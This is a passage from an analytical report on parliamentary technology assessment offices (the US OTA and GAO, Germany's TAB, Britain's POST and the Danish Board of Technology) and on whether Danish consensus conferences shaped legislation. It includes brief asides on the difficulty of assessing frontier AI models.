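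Congress more than tripled the programme's funding in the three years after Carter's paper, so it does not seem to have simply followed the advice. According to the Congressional Budget Office, the Defense Department's spending on the programme rose from $1.0 billion in 1984 to $1.4 billion in 1985, $2.7 billion in 1986 and $3.2 billion in 1987. Congress did give Reagan less than he wanted, cutting his 1987 request from $4.8 billion to $3.5 billion, according to Scribner in *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast*. The $3.5 billion seems to include the Energy Department's share. The defence budget for the programme then stayed at about $3.6 billion a year from 1988 to 1990.

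The New Atlantis credits the third study with giving Democrats "ammunition" to scale the programme back. That is plausible for the 1988 budget, which Congress settled in December 1987, four months after it received the classified version. But Congress had started cutting Reagan's requests earlier, and OTA's work was not the only possible influence. The American Physical Society published a sceptical report on beam weapons in April 1987, and Scribner mentions that members were angry about the administration's new reading of the treaty limiting missile defences. OTA probably helped limit spending, but nobody has traced a particular cut to its work.

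Carter's technical judgement has held up. The programme ended in 1993 without deploying any of the beam weapons he had assessed. So advice about a capability that does not exist can be good, at least when well-understood physics limits what anyone could build. Assessors of frontier AI have no comparable theory for predicting what the next model will be unable to do. Carter also got his information from government laboratories, which could give a congressional contractor a clearance, whereas the equivalent information about an unreleased AI model belongs to a company.

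### Lie detectors, power lines and an unwanted list

OTA's influence is easier to trace where the technology already existed. In 1983 a congressional committee asked it about the polygraph, or lie detector. OTA reviewed the published research but did no experiments. It found no scientific validity in using polygraphs to screen employees. In criminal investigations they did better than chance, but with considerable error rates. In 1988 Congress strictly limited employers' use of polygraphs, and The New Atlantis attributes the law "in no small part" to OTA's findings.

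Keiper also describes a 1994 study of the Social Security Administration's plan to spend more than $1 billion on new computers. OTA considered the plan sound but believed the agency had given too little thought to how it would use the computers. By Keiper's account, Congress chose among the options OTA presented and saved several hundred million dollars, enough to cover OTA's whole budget for a decade or more.

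Electricity is a better example of looking ahead. In the 1980s most American utilities warned that the grid would collapse if Congress let more companies compete to supply power. OTA studied the question before there was a bill to vote on, and concluded that competition was technically workable if Congress introduced it carefully. Congress opened the wholesale market in 1992. This account comes from Blair, who told Statecraft that Congress had "benefited enormously". He ran OTA's energy programme, so he may overstate its influence.

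OTA's most ambitious attempt at early warning failed. In the late 1970s its second director, Russell Peterson, asked more than 5,000 outsiders which long-term subjects Congress ought to study. The resulting list included water supply, food supply and population growth. Many board members also chaired committees, and they rejected the plan because long studies of such subjects would use up staff they wanted for their own requests. Senator Orrin Hatch was particularly angry that the list mentioned contraception, and Peterson resigned in early 1979. Kunkle concludes that Congress controlled OTA so tightly that the agency became an information service answering requests and kept little of the independent early-warning role its founders had imagined.

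OTA also sometimes reported on a problem early without much effect. It published a report on tanker safety in 1975 and reissued it in 1990, after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska. *In Memoriam* (Houghton, 1995), a farewell by a Republican congressman who had fought to save OTA, cites the reissue as evidence that the agency's work lasted. The work did last, but the reissue also suggests that Congress had left part of the problem unsolved for fifteen years.

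### Whose judgement went into the reports?

Richard Sclove, a long-standing advocate of citizen participation, criticised OTA in a report for the Woodrow Wilson Center, a Washington research institute. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, he thought OTA identified ethical and social consequences inconsistently. In his view, it missed effects that arise when seemingly unrelated technologies interact, and it failed to explain how one technology can set off a chain of further social and technical changes. He also thought that OTA never developed a way to gather the informed views of ordinary people, and that by presenting its work as objective, it hid the value judgements involved in deciding what to study and how.

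The missile studies support his last point. Carter's arithmetic was neutral, but his bleakest conclusion depended on his choice to test a near-perfect defence of cities. That choice was reasonable because Reagan's speech had promised something similar. Supporters who wanted only to protect some missile silos could still feel that Carter had judged the programme by a standard it could not meet.

Former staff members rejected the charge that OTA had left citizens out. One called it "outrageous" and said the process was "nothing if not participatory". Houghton mentions a study of offshore energy, begun in 1975, that involved nearly 15,000 people, and another that included about 800 African farmers and herders. Participation on this scale doesn't quite meet Sclove's objection, because he wanted laypeople who had had time to study a question and argue about it, and OTA mostly heard from organised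 interests. Another former staff member, Fred Wood, conceded that even this participation took a long time and was sometimes unbalanced.

Sclove's remedy would have made OTA's studies longer, when the commonest complaint in Congress was that they already took too long.

### Why Congress closed it

In November 1994 the Republicans won both chambers of Congress for the first time in four decades, after promising to cut Congress's spending. They ended OTA's funding, and it closed on 29 September 1995. The House had not appointed its members to OTA's board that year. It voted to move the office's functions to the Congressional Research Service, but the Senate's appropriations committee refused.

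Cost alone cannot explain the decision to close OTA, which took about one per cent of Congress's own budget. Blair points out that its small size made it a convenient sacrifice, because the new majority could boast of abolishing an entire agency while giving up very little.

The official reason for closing OTA was duplication. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee in charge of the cut, told colleagues that other agencies did "the same thing" as OTA, though he called its work "invaluable". The Senate committee undermined this argument when it rejected the merger of OTA and the research service, explaining that the two had quite different purposes and methods and that combining them would substantially harm the research service.

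Slowness was a more serious complaint. Robert Walker, who chaired the House science committee when OTA closed, later said its reports too often arrived well after Congress had decided. A two-year study is useless for a vote next month, but none of the several critics the Congressional Research Service quotes on this point names a report that came too late. Julie Gorte, a former OTA staff member, told Keiper that the office dealt with "termites in the basement" rather than the wolf at the door. The National Academies, which Packard suggested as a substitute, often took longer than OTA.

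Many Republicans also thought that OTA was biased. In 1977 a Republican resigned from its board, complaining that Senator Edward Kennedy dominated it. Former employees told Keiper that the staff were "80 to 90 percent Democratic", and in 1993 Gibbons left to become President Clinton's science adviser. The missile studies added to the perception of bias. At a board meeting in March 1984, a month before Carter's paper came out, the Republican senator Ted Stevens worried that such partisan subjects might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of OTA.

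However, the timing does not fit a simple story of revenge. The first two missile studies appeared while Republicans controlled the Senate, from 1981 until January 1987. In the same period, Congress raised OTA's staff limit and ordered the third study. The office's budget, adjusted for inflation, peaked in 1992. Blair, who worked at OTA, does not think the missile reports were the most significant reason for the closure. He has an interest in defending his former colleagues, but the budget figures support his view.

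He puts more weight on OTA's lack of support among ordinary members. It had worked mainly for committee chairs, and in 1995 about a third of the members were new and barely knew it existed. The Federation of American Scientists reaches a similar conclusion from the archive: OTA had earned trust, but too few members ever used it. The Federation wants Congress to rebuild the office, and this is the most hopeful explanation for supporters of that goal, because better design could fix a lack of demand more easily than it could fix partisanship.

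Houghton reports that OTA served 30 to 60 committees and subcommittees a year. That is a lot of demand for an office of its size, and it doesn't fit this explanation well. But the demand came from the people who ran the committees, and in January 1995 the Democrats among them lost their chairmanships.

Bruce Bimber's *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) helps explain why so few others defended OTA. Bimber, a political scientist, argues that OTA learned to stay neutral because it had to satisfy both parties and many committees at once. He writes, in a passage quoted in The New Atlantis, that it "typically labored in comparatively obscure fields", where it helped committees frame issues without visibly swinging votes. Neutrality kept OTA open while power in Congress was divided or stable, but it gave neither party a strong reason to fight for the office.

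The most convincing explanation is therefore that the new majority wanted a symbolic cut and OTA had too few defenders to prevent one. The old resentments mattered because they left even fewer Republicans willing to speak up for it. Gibbons warned in 2005 that a revived OTA would not be safe if its studies kept inconveniencing powerful interests, and Blair told Statecraft that he agrees, given today's more partisan Congress.

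### The auditors take over

Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so it could bring OTA back just by funding it. In October 2026, supporters were preparing a bipartisan bill to rebuild the office. The nearest thing to a successor has been the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional auditor.

GAO began with a trial in 2001, when Congress allowed it to spend up to $500,000 on a single technology assessment. GAO chose to assess the use of fingerprints and other biometrics at the border, consulted 35 outside experts, and published its report in November 2002. Keiper calls the result impressive, but an external review found it only minimally useful to Congress, perhaps because GAO had little experience of analysing policy choices. In 2004 the House rejected a proposal to give GAO $30 million for a proper technology assessment centre. A permanent programme followed in 2008, with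 $2.5 million.

The Congressional Research Service counts 16 technology assessments by GAO between 2002 and April 2020, about as many as OTA finished in one year. In 2019 GAO set up a larger science and technology team of 49 people, with plans to expand it to as many as 140, close to OTA's old staff limit. GAO's output has risen since then, and it also publishes two-page briefings for members who would not read a long report. The staff numbers are not quite comparable with OTA's, because GAO's team also audits federal science programmes and advises on the cost of engineering projects.

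Blair thinks that GAO's assessments still lack the outside review and expert advice that made OTA's strong. Another OTA veteran, Christopher Hill, wrote in 2003 that GAO "looks back, carefully", as auditors should. Auditors normally start with a programme that has already spent some money and ask what it achieved, whereas Carter had to start with a speech.

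## What have European parliamentary offices changed?

Germany's parliamentary office, TAB, modeled most of its tasks on OTA's, but the Bundestag oversees it differently. OTA worked mainly for committee chairs and lost its supporters when the chairs changed hands in 1995. TAB can start a study only if every party on the research committee accepts the topic. It has survived every change of government since 1990 and written more than 200 reports. Most of the evidence on whether those reports changed anything comes from Grunwald, who runs the office.

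### How the Bundestag orders a study

In each 18-month round, TAB's staff sort the 40 to 50 requests by scientific criteria and the office's resources, then propose a list of about 12. Each party has one member who follows technology assessment on its behalf. The research committee negotiates over the list until nobody objects, which sometimes changes the topics. For a difficult subject, TAB may write a preliminary study so members can narrow the question before committing to the full project.

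Politicians then leave the work to TAB, which commissions expert reports from research institutions and condenses them into one report with several courses of action. TAB's head takes no instructions from the Karlsruhe institute that operates the office, so the institute can't use TAB to lobby for itself. The research committee formally approves the finished report, but this means only that TAB has delivered what the Bundestag ordered. The parties start arguing about the content afterwards.

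Grunwald describes this as a separation of mandates, in which scientists supply the knowledge and politicians choose the questions, judge the answers and decide what to do. He credits the consensus rule with sparing TAB the party-political trouble OTA had. That is plausible, since Carter's missile defence paper, which reached the Senate without a vote of OTA's board, could hardly have come out of TAB that way. But topics that every party can accept don't make headlines, and Grunwald concedes that the public hardly notices most of TAB's reports.

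The procedure also favours subjects that politicians already care about. Grunwald counts this as a strength, because it stops TAB from studying things in which the Bundestag has no interest. It is a handicap for a technology that few members have heard of. The Danish Board of Technology, Denmark's office, had a similar filter. It looked for a problem to solve and for somebody who needed the answer, and it did not want to deal with "open scientific questions", according to Ganzevles and van Est (2012), in *TA Practices in Europe*, a comparison of the offices written largely by the offices themselves. An early-stage technology consists mostly of open scientific questions. (TAB also monitors scientific trends on its own initiative, which gives it another way to find topics.)

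The offices cite the number of requests they receive as a sign that members value their work. By that measure, TAB's position may have weakened a little. In EPTA's 2017 comparative table, TAB mentioned a recent round with close to 70 suggestions, while Grunwald now reports 40 to 50. TAB still receives more than three times as many suggestions as it can take on.

### Summer time and blackouts

Grunwald names three studies that had direct consequences, including one on the twice-yearly clock change. The Bundestag could not have abolished the change alone because, as its petitions committee has explained, an EU directive binds all member states and only the European Commission can propose a new one. So the Christian Democrats passed TAB's study to the European Parliament through their European party. Grunwald writes that the study led to the abolition of summer time there in 2019, subject to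 an agreement among the member states.

The member states have never agreed, and Europeans still change their clocks. The Commission proposed ending the practice in September 2018, and the European Parliament voted for the idea in March 2019 by 410 to 192. The proposal also needed approval from the Council, where national governments vote, and it stalled there the same year. In 2025 Poland suggested a two-year trial of permanent summer time, but other governments wanted more analysis first. The Council of the European Union's *Ongoing study on discontinuing seasonal time changes* (2026) describes the resulting study for the Commission, which began in February 2026, compares ten scenarios and was due to finish by the end of the year. Also in February, the Legislative Train's *Directive discontinuing seasonal changes of time* (2026), an entry in the European Parliament's tracker of pending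 laws, listed the proposal as "blocked".

"Abolition" is therefore inaccurate, and TAB's influence on the vote is also uncertain. The Commission's 2018 public consultation had already drawn 4.6 million replies, 84 per cent of them in favour of ending the clock changes, so Members of the European Parliament had little need of TAB's report to learn which way opinion leaned.

TAB's 2011 blackout study has a better claim to have changed something. It described what a long power cut across a large part of Germany would do, and concluded that many people would die within days. According to Ganzevles and van Est, it reached politicians through a preliminary study, a discussion of the draft with the parties' representatives, and a public committee meeting. Grunwald reports that the authorities then reviewed their civil protection plans and took measures to protect the public and the infrastructure.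 He doesn't name the measures, so his claim is hard to check. However, the study was one of the few from TAB that the wider public noticed, and the Austrian parliament later ordered its own study of blackouts.

Neither case is much evidence about acting early, because summer time and electricity grids are both old. The same is true of a Dutch success, which concerned the existing trade in human body material. The Rathenau Instituut reports in EPTA's table that "Baby for Sale", a television documentary from its project on that trade, led the Dutch cabinet to adopt an official position. If the institute is right about the cause, the documentary influenced the cabinet directly.

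### Nanotechnology as a test of early advice

TAB's nanotechnology study comes closest to upstream work. It preceded the Bundestag's 2003 request for research into health risks. Nanotechnology deals with structures of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Materials can behave differently at that size, which is why engineers want them and toxicologists worried about them.

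By 2003 scientists had reason to suspect that engineered nanomaterials could be harmful. In the early 1990s, researchers in Rochester, New York, had found that very fine particles of titanium dioxide inflamed the lungs of rats more than the same weight of coarser particles did. Early in 2003, two American teams reported that carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon, caused clumps of inflamed tissue when placed in the lungs of mice and rats. Nobody had shown that an engineered nanomaterial had made a person ill, but the ETC Group, a campaigning organisation, was already demanding a moratorium.

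The technology was already in a few products when TAB was advising on it, though. Some sunscreens contained titanium dioxide nanoparticles, but many of the more ambitious uses that promoters described existed only on paper.

Money for safety research did follow. In 2006 the German research ministry launched NanoCare, a three-year project in which universities and companies tested whether engineered particles affect health. It cost about 7.6 million euros, of which industry paid roughly a third. The German public sector was then spending about 300 million euros a year on nanotechnology as a whole. NanoCare was not the only safety project, but promoting nanotechnology clearly received far more money than studying its risks.

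It is less clear that the ministry paid for this work because of TAB. Grunwald traces the Bundestag's request to the study, but we can only guess that the request led to the funding. The European Commission was funding research on nanoparticle safety by 2003, and in 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering called for much more of it. A German research minister would have heard the same advice from several sources.

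Regulation came later from the EU, whose cosmetics regulation of November 2009 was its first law with specific rules on nanomaterials. Manufacturers did not have to label them until 2013. In 2018 the EU added detailed requirements for nanomaterials to REACH, its general law on chemicals, and these took effect in January 2020. France set up a compulsory national register of nanomaterials, but Germany did not. The wait for chemical safety rules lasted seventeen years, and nothing suggests that the Bundestag's request shortened it.

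In this case, early advice helped a parliament ask for knowledge but did little to steer the technology. The request was still worthwhile. In 2008 a British-led team found that long, stiff nanotubes injected into mice caused the same kind of inflammation as asbestos, which made the early worry look sensible. The request was also easy to support, because members didn't have to decide whether nanotechnology was good or bad, or define an act to forbid.

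Risk research of this kind depends on access to the material. A toxicologist can buy nanotubes or make them in a laboratory, but if a parliament asked for research on the risks of an unreleased AI model, the researchers would need the company that trained it to give them access.

### What studies of the British office found

The fullest evidence on how members use research comes from Britain. In *The Role of Research in the UK Parliament*, Kenny, Rose and colleagues (2017) surveyed or interviewed 157 members, members' staff and parliamentary officials. They also followed two select committees, which investigate particular subjects, and two bills on their way through both Houses, observing the work and reading the documents. The study isn't fully independent, though it isn't promotional either. One of the five researchers was an adviser at POST, another headed one of its sections and a third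 had been its director.

Eighty-three of the 85 people who answered a survey question agreed that research was useful in their parliamentary work. This result is less impressive than it looks, because only 11 of them were MPs and people who dislike research probably don't fill in surveys about it. Respondents also used "research" to mean almost any kind of information. When asked which types they used most, MPs and their staff most often chose statistics, while parliamentary officials most often chose expert opinion.

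Members used research to question ministers and suggest amendments, but also to support views they already held, look well informed and score points against opponents. When 88 respondents ranked what made them read or use a piece of research, the credibility of its source came first and its relevance second. Kenny and colleagues could not establish how people judged credibility, and it seemed to them that few people checked the quality of evidence. This habit benefits any parliamentary office, charity or company with a good reputation.

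POST's own reach was modest. Cactus' *Politics and policy*, a summary of the study on the website of a science communications company, reports that 21 per cent of MPs and 19 per cent of their staff reported using POST, while 78 per cent used the House of Commons Library. By contrast, most of the 50 parliamentarians surveyed in 2009 had used POST's briefings repeatedly. Neither sample is strong evidence. If about as many MPs answered the question about use as answered the one on usefulness, 21 per cent would be two or three people. The surveys may also have asked about different things, since a member can read a briefing from a debate pack without thinking of POST as a source. The Library's lead is easier to believe, because the Library answers individual members' questions quickly.

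Briefings also compete with many other sources. Charities and other non-profits supplied much of the evidence that committees in the case studies received, and universities supplied little. Committee staff seldom had time to search the literature, so they relied on what others sent them. For bills in the Commons, party managers helped choose the expert witnesses, some of whom were there for political purposes.

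One easily traced effect of this research was on POST. The office set up a unit to connect academics with parliamentary staff, and its head at the time, Grant Hill-Cawthorne, said the findings had helped to shape its strategy, according to the University of Reading's *Expertise welcome in policy making but gaps between what academics are giving*.

POST's current head, Bennett (2026), gives more recent figures in *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology*. The office has 13 permanent staff and can produce about 30 major briefings a year, each taking three to six months. Between January and July 2025, 54 parliamentary debates, committee reports and Library briefings cited its work. Three members cited it in one debate on generative AI in schools. Bennett points out that such counts miss private meetings and members who use a briefing without mentioning it.

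The counts also mix very different uses of evidence. Bennett summarises a 2023 review of the research on legislatures by Mathieu Ouimet and colleagues, which found that evidence can help legislators decide, make them reflect, or serve a strategic or political purpose. A citation in Hansard could reflect any of these uses. Bennett also claims that committees sometimes use POST's work to choose what to investigate. The government must respond to an inquiry, so a briefing that prompts one has changed something even if no law follows.

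Even when a decision is well documented, it can be impossible to isolate a parliamentary office's influence on it. When the Commons approved mitochondrial replacement in February 2015, some politicians called the vote a triumph of scientific advice. POST had published a briefing on the treatment two years earlier. But the HFEA had also convened an expert panel to review its safety, the Nuffield Council had published an ethical inquiry, and scientists and patients' groups had campaigned for it. POST was one of several advisers saying broadly compatible things, so no one can separate its effect on the vote from theirs.

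### Comparing the offices

Researchers have compared the offices' structures more thoroughly than their effects. Ganzevles and van Est used interviews, archives and websites to describe offices in eight countries and regions, then added eight more organisations, including OTA and GAO. They sorted them into five models by how much parliament, government, science and the rest of society take part in running each office. Parliament dominates in France and Finland, for example, while all four take part in the Netherlands and Norway. The scheme is useful for designing an office, but it can't show which model changes more decisions, because Ganzevles and van Est did not measure decisions and the offices themselves supplied most of the case studies.

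In a 2012 study for the European Parliament, Christien Enzing and colleagues argued that independent institutes such as Switzerland's TA-SWISS have the most visible effects on what people know and think. The Dutch documentary is consistent with this. But independent institutes don't necessarily have more effect on laws. Many people who work inside parliaments believe they have less, because an office has to be close to members for anyone to use it.

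Ganzevles and van Est wrote their comparison for PACITA (Parliaments and Civil Society in Technology Assessment), a four-year EU-funded project that began in April 2011. Its 15 partners, led by the Danish Board of Technology, wanted to spread technology assessment to countries without an office. The figures in PACITA's *Final Report Summary* are counts of activities: two summer schools, four training seminars with about 30 people at each, two conferences, and a day in October 2014 on which 1,035 citizens in 11 countries discussed sustainable consumption. They do not measure whether any government consumed or legislated differently afterwards.

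A fairer test of PACITA is whether new offices opened. The project's researchers studied the obstacles in seven European countries that had none. EPTA's website now lists bodies in Lithuania, Portugal and Wallonia, the French-speaking region of Belgium, as associate members, and PACITA had partners in all three places. That is a respectable result for a training and lobbying project, if PACITA caused it. PACITA also had partners in Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Ireland, but the website lists no associate members from those countries. During the same four years, two of the project's partners lost the backing of their parliaments.

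### How Denmark and Flanders gave up their offices

The Danish Board of Technology opened in the mid-1980s and was famous abroad for its citizen panels, but it also worked closely with members of parliament. From 2004 to 2007 it ran a panel on Denmark's energy future, with about 20 participants representing all the parties. The panel held four public hearings, and specialists built it a computer model to test ways of halving both oil use and carbon dioxide emissions by 2025. According to the Board, every party supported the resulting scenarios, which then informed the negotiations on a new energy strategy in 2007.

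Four years later, in November 2011, the same parliament abolished the Board's grant of about 10 million kroner a year (1.4 million euros) to help pay for an increase in research spending that the parties were negotiating. This was unexpected, because left-of-centre parties had created the Board and a centre-left government had just taken office. A right-wing government had already tried to close the Board in 2001, but parliament kept it open with a smaller budget.

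Ganzevles and van Est report that the decision soon embarrassed the people who made it. Consultation on the bill brought in far more support for the Board, from Denmark and abroad, than any of them had expected, and most parties still liked it. By then the budget deal was done. On 20 June 2012 a private foundation took over the Board's work and staff, with about one million euros for the transition. The foundation is funded by commissions and project grants. Denmark, once a model for other parliaments, is now an associate member of EPTA.

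In its 2013 entry in EPTA's table, the Board attributed its fall to Danish politics, which it said had hardened into a left and a right bloc over ten years. Parties that no longer looked for agreement had less use for independent assessments. An office in this position will naturally prefer to blame politics rather than its own work, but others could check the Board's supporting claim that parliamentary committees had asked it for far fewer hearings in the previous five years.

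The Danish Board lost its grant much as OTA lost its funding, though without the hostility. Each was a small office that many people admired but few relied on, which made it a convenient place to save money. The Danish case is in some ways more discouraging because the parties that cut the grant did not object to the Board's conclusions. They no longer needed the Board enough to defend it during a negotiation about something else.

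The Flemish Parliament in Belgium closed its technology assessment institute in 2012, after little more than ten years. Unlike the Danish Board, the institute did not continue as a foundation. It had worked directly for its parliament, so closeness to members does not guarantee an office's survival either.

Austria, by contrast, has slowly built up technology assessment for its parliament. Parliament announced plans for a permanent advisory system in April 2013, according to the Institute of Technology Assessment's *Milestone for TA in Austria* (2013). The institute, part of the Austrian Academy of Sciences, began regular work for parliament under contract in 2017. Its *Technology assessment for the Austrian Parliament* puts the contract's value at 200,000 euros a year. The institute supplied reports on new developments twice a year, and members ordered four longer studies, on electricity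 storage, 5G and health, cybersecurity, and blackouts.

Early in 2023 the president of the lower house, Wolfgang Sobotka, said that all the parties wanted to continue. Michael Nentwich, director of the Institute of Technology Assessment, welcomed what the institute's *Press Conference* called a decision to "perpetuate" the advice. But the legal basis was only a three-year contract, awarded in November 2022, according to the institute's *To be continued* (2022). The service continued after that term, and the institute's *Larvae as plant protection?* (2026) describes another report delivered to parliament in June 2026. As in Germany, an advisory board with a member from each party can order studies by consensus.

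A three-year contract may be less of a weakness than it looks. The Danish Board was abolished even though it had its own Act of parliament. TAB has lasted 36 years on contracts of no more than five years, and the Bundestag approved the current one unanimously in 2023. TAB needs the support of each new parliament, and winning it takes constant work. Grunwald estimates that 60 to 80 per cent of a typical committee's members are new after an election, and most of them have never heard of the office.

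## Do consensus conferences change what parliaments decide?

In a consensus conference, a panel of ordinary citizens questions experts about a technology and writes a report for parliament. This was the Danish Board of Technology's best-known method, and other countries began copying it long before the Board lost its grant. Advocates credit the conferences of the late 1980s with influencing three Danish decisions: parliament left genetically modified animals out of a state research programme, limited genetic testing by employers and insurers, and banned nearly all food irradiation. Parliamentary records support much of the claim about genetic testing but count against the claim about animals. The claim about irradiation remains unproven.

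### How a conference works

The name comes from American medicine. According to the Open University's *The consensus conference concept*, the US National Institutes of Health began holding "consensus development conferences" in the late 1970s, on medical practices that raised social questions science alone could not answer. Those panels were mostly doctors and scientists, whereas the Danish Board used panels of laypeople. Denmark held more than 20 conferences between 1987 and 2011, according to Participedia, an online encyclopaedia of public participation.

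Sclove (2010), in *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, describes the procedure. (He organised the first American version, so he is a well-informed guide but hardly a neutral one.)

1. The Board picks a topic that parliament will soon have to deal with. It should be broader than the toxicity of one chemical and narrower than a national environmental strategy. A steering committee oversees the project, typically with an academic, an industry researcher, a trade unionist and someone from a public interest group, so that no single interest controls it.
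2. The Board advertises in newspapers or writes to a random sample of 2,000 people. Between 100 and 200 send back a page about themselves and their reasons for wanting to take part. The Board chooses about 15 who roughly reflect the mix of the Danish population, and avoids people who already know a lot about the subject or have a particular interest in it. The panel should have no position to defend.
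3. At a first preparatory weekend, the panel discusses a background paper with a neutral facilitator and starts to write its questions. This gives the citizens a say in what the conference is about before any expert has spoken to them.
4. The Board looks for experts who can answer those questions, including specialists in ethics and people from unions, industry and environmental groups. At a second weekend, the panel reads more and sharpens the questions. The experts then prepare short answers in plain language.
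5. A four-day public forum follows in the parliament building, where members and journalists can easily drop in. On the first day each expert speaks for 20 to 30 minutes and takes questions. On the second the panel cross-examines them, which brings out disagreements that a written report might smooth over. Then the experts leave.
6. The panel writes its report, usually 15 to 30 pages, by the end of the third day. On the fourth the experts may correct plain factual errors but can't touch the conclusions, and the panel presents the report to the press.

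The report covers what the panel agrees on and records the disagreements that remain. *The Danish Consensus Conference*, a critical evaluation of the method, explains that consensus should not come from a majority vote or from negotiation.

Sclove says that participatory methods usually take between two and twelve months, less time than the US Office of Technology Assessment usually took. The panels could also make fairly subtle judgements. A 1992 panel on genetically engineered animals worried that patents would encourage people to treat animals as mere objects, and that altered animals might out-compete wild ones, but it saw no appreciable ecological danger in altered cows kept behind a fence.

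Some consensus conferences took up a technology early in its development. The Danish Board of Technology's *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy* (1995) gives the conclusions of a panel that met only five years after researchers began testing gene therapy on people.

### Animals in the research programme

Denmark was wary of gene technology before any lay panel met. In response to a heated public debate, parliament passed a law in 1986 that practically banned the release of genetically modified organisms (Toft, *Denmark*, 1996). The Danish Board of Technology held its first consensus conference, on gene technology in industry and agriculture, in 1987. Sclove writes that the conferences of the late 1980s influenced parliament to exclude genetically modified animals from the government's first biotechnology research programme.

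The government had proposed this programme in November 1986, with 500 million kroner to spend by 1990. In the Danish parliament's first debate (Folketinget, 1986), the first four speakers, each from a different party, all supported the programme, and none asked for animals to be excluded. By 7 May 1987 the research committee had added a ban on funding the genetic manipulation of humans and higher animals, except for experiments on animal cells (Folketinget, *Betænkning over Forslag til folketingsbeslutning*, 1987).

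The lay panel may have met too late to cause the exclusion. In the final debate on 21 May, printed in Folketinget's *Anden (sidste) behandling af beslutningsforslag nr. B 44* (1987), Elisabeth Bruun Olesen of the small Left Socialist party mentioned a conference on gene technology that the Board had "just held". If the conference took place after 7 May, the committee's text already contained the exclusion. If it took place a little earlier, the panel could have influenced the committee, but then the members who defended the exclusion would have had good reason to cite the panel.

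They gave other reasons. Jytte Hilden, a Social Democrat, told the chamber that at countless meetings around the country she had seen audiences terrified of fantasy animals. She attributed the exclusion partly to the time members had had for discussion. The committee's chairman, Rahbæk Møller of the Socialist People's Party, said that nobody now needed to fear that the programme would be used to develop mythical beasts. Only Bruun Olesen mentioned the conference. She said the participants had disagreed about gene technology but had been united in their doubts, which she took as a reason to hold a proper public debate before parliament spent any money. Her party voted against the programme, which passed by 103 votes to 6.

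The environmental organisation NOAH had also written to the committee in March 1987. It argued that livestock breeding attracted plenty of commercial interest and needed nothing from the public programme, and it objected on ethical grounds to giving cows growth hormone. So members were hearing similar worries from campaigners and at their own public meetings. The panel was probably another sign of the mood that had already led to the 1986 law.

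The programme did strengthen the Board. The government had first proposed five million kroner a year for information and technology assessment, which Rahbæk Møller had called far too little. The final version gave the Board control of three million for the rest of 1987, six million for 1988 and more after that. According to Sclove, the Board subsidised more than 600 local debates on biotechnology in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Those debates must have reached many more Danes than a conference with 15 seats.

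### Genetic tests for jobs and insurance

The evidence is much better for genetic testing. In 1989 the Board held a consensus conference on human genetics jointly with parliament's research committee. In January 1991, members proposed that parliament order the government to draft a ban on genetic tests in hiring and in the sale of insurance and pensions. In their explanatory remarks to Folketinget, they cited the conference as having dealt with the same subject. Politicians have rarely cited a citizens' panel in a document that led to a law in the history of technology assessment.

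There was also no obvious majority already in favour of the ban. The proposal largely repeated one from the 1989–90 session. In committee, the Social Democrats and the Socialist People's Party supported the ban, while the Conservatives, the Liberals, the Progress Party and the Centre Democrats opposed it. The opponents said that nobody was using genetic tests for these purposes or planning to in the near future, and that too little was known about what the tests could do. They wanted Folketinget to watch developments closely instead.

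Folketinget nevertheless passed the resolution on 25 April 1991. The two parties that had backed it in committee did not hold a majority between them, so the result must have depended on members of smaller parties. The vote does not show whether the panel persuaded any of them.

A ban took much longer. The government introduced a bill in April 1992 and again that October. In February 1993, Rahbæk Møller, Dinesen and colleagues proposed their own bill, *Forslag til Lov om forbud mod anvendelse af genetiske test* (1993), which suggests that no ban was yet in force. Participedia's *The Danish Board of Technology Foundation* (2010) reports that a consensus conference helped to get blood tests for job applicants banned in 1992. If that refers to the same law, the date is wrong, because Parliament did not restrict employers until 1996 or insurers until 1997.

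The delay improved the law somewhat. The early proposals would have banned genetic testing as a method. When Folketinget debated a new bill on employees in its 1994–95 session, one speaker welcomed the end of that approach, because a gene test is only one of many ways to discover a hereditary trait. An ordinary blood test can reveal some traits, and anyone can see a person's eye colour. Two years later, in the debate on the insurance bill, a Social Democrat said it was right to regulate the purpose and use of the information, whatever the method of examination. Britain's 1990 cloning clause, by contrast, had been written around one laboratory procedure.

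Denmark also acted before the practice it was banning had begun. Genetic tests existed, but the insurers' association and the pension funds' council had told the justice minister that their members did not use them and had no plans to. In its remarks to Folketinget, the government described the aim as countering a future development and traced the bill back to the 1991 resolution. The opponents of 1991 had treated the absence of the practice as a reason to wait, but it also meant that no insurer had to give anything up under the ban.

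The conference was therefore probably one of several direct influences on the 1991 resolution. Turning the resolution into law took another five to six years and much redrafting.

### Food irradiation

In 1989 the Board held a conference on food irradiation, which uses ionising radiation to kill microbes. Sclove writes that the Board's conferences influenced parliament to prohibit irradiation for everything except dry spices.

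Denmark did not allow irradiation at the time. In the 1989–90 session, the Socialist People's Party complained to the Folketing that a food bill could indirectly let in treatments, such as irradiation, that were "not permitted in Denmark today". Parliament may have turned against irradiation because of the panel, or irradiation may never have had general approval, in which case the panel merely endorsed the existing policy. Crediting the panel would require evidence that a majority had been ready to allow irradiation before the panel reported, and Sclove does not provide it.

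More broadly, he credits European technology assessment, including citizens' panels, with a part in Europe's caution about genetically modified food and its stricter regulation of chemicals. He calls the closure of the American office, while the European ones carried on, "something of a natural experiment". But Europe and the United States also differ in their parties, courts and farm lobbies, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the assessment offices. Denmark had also adopted one of the strictest gene technology laws anywhere before its first panel met.

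### What Danish members thought

The best-known attempt to measure the conferences' influence is Simon Joss's *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* (1998). Joss surveyed members of the Danish parliament by post, interviewed some of them in depth, and reported a representative opinion poll of the public.

Participedia gives figures from a European study that is almost certainly his. Three quarters of the members knew about consensus conferences, and about half of those had attended one. But only 13 per cent of those who knew about the conferences, or about one in ten of all members, thought that they sometimes led to discussions, debates or initiatives in parliament. That is low, since a single debate would have been enough for a yes. If anything, the figure may be too high, because people interested in a subject tend to be more likely to return questionnaires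 about it.

The interviews were more favorable than the survey. Sclove reports that Joss found members generally appreciative, and that several eagerly pulled conference reports from their office shelves. This is consistent with the survey, because members can value a report for what it teaches them and still see no sign that it changed parliament's business, as would be expected if its influence were indirect.

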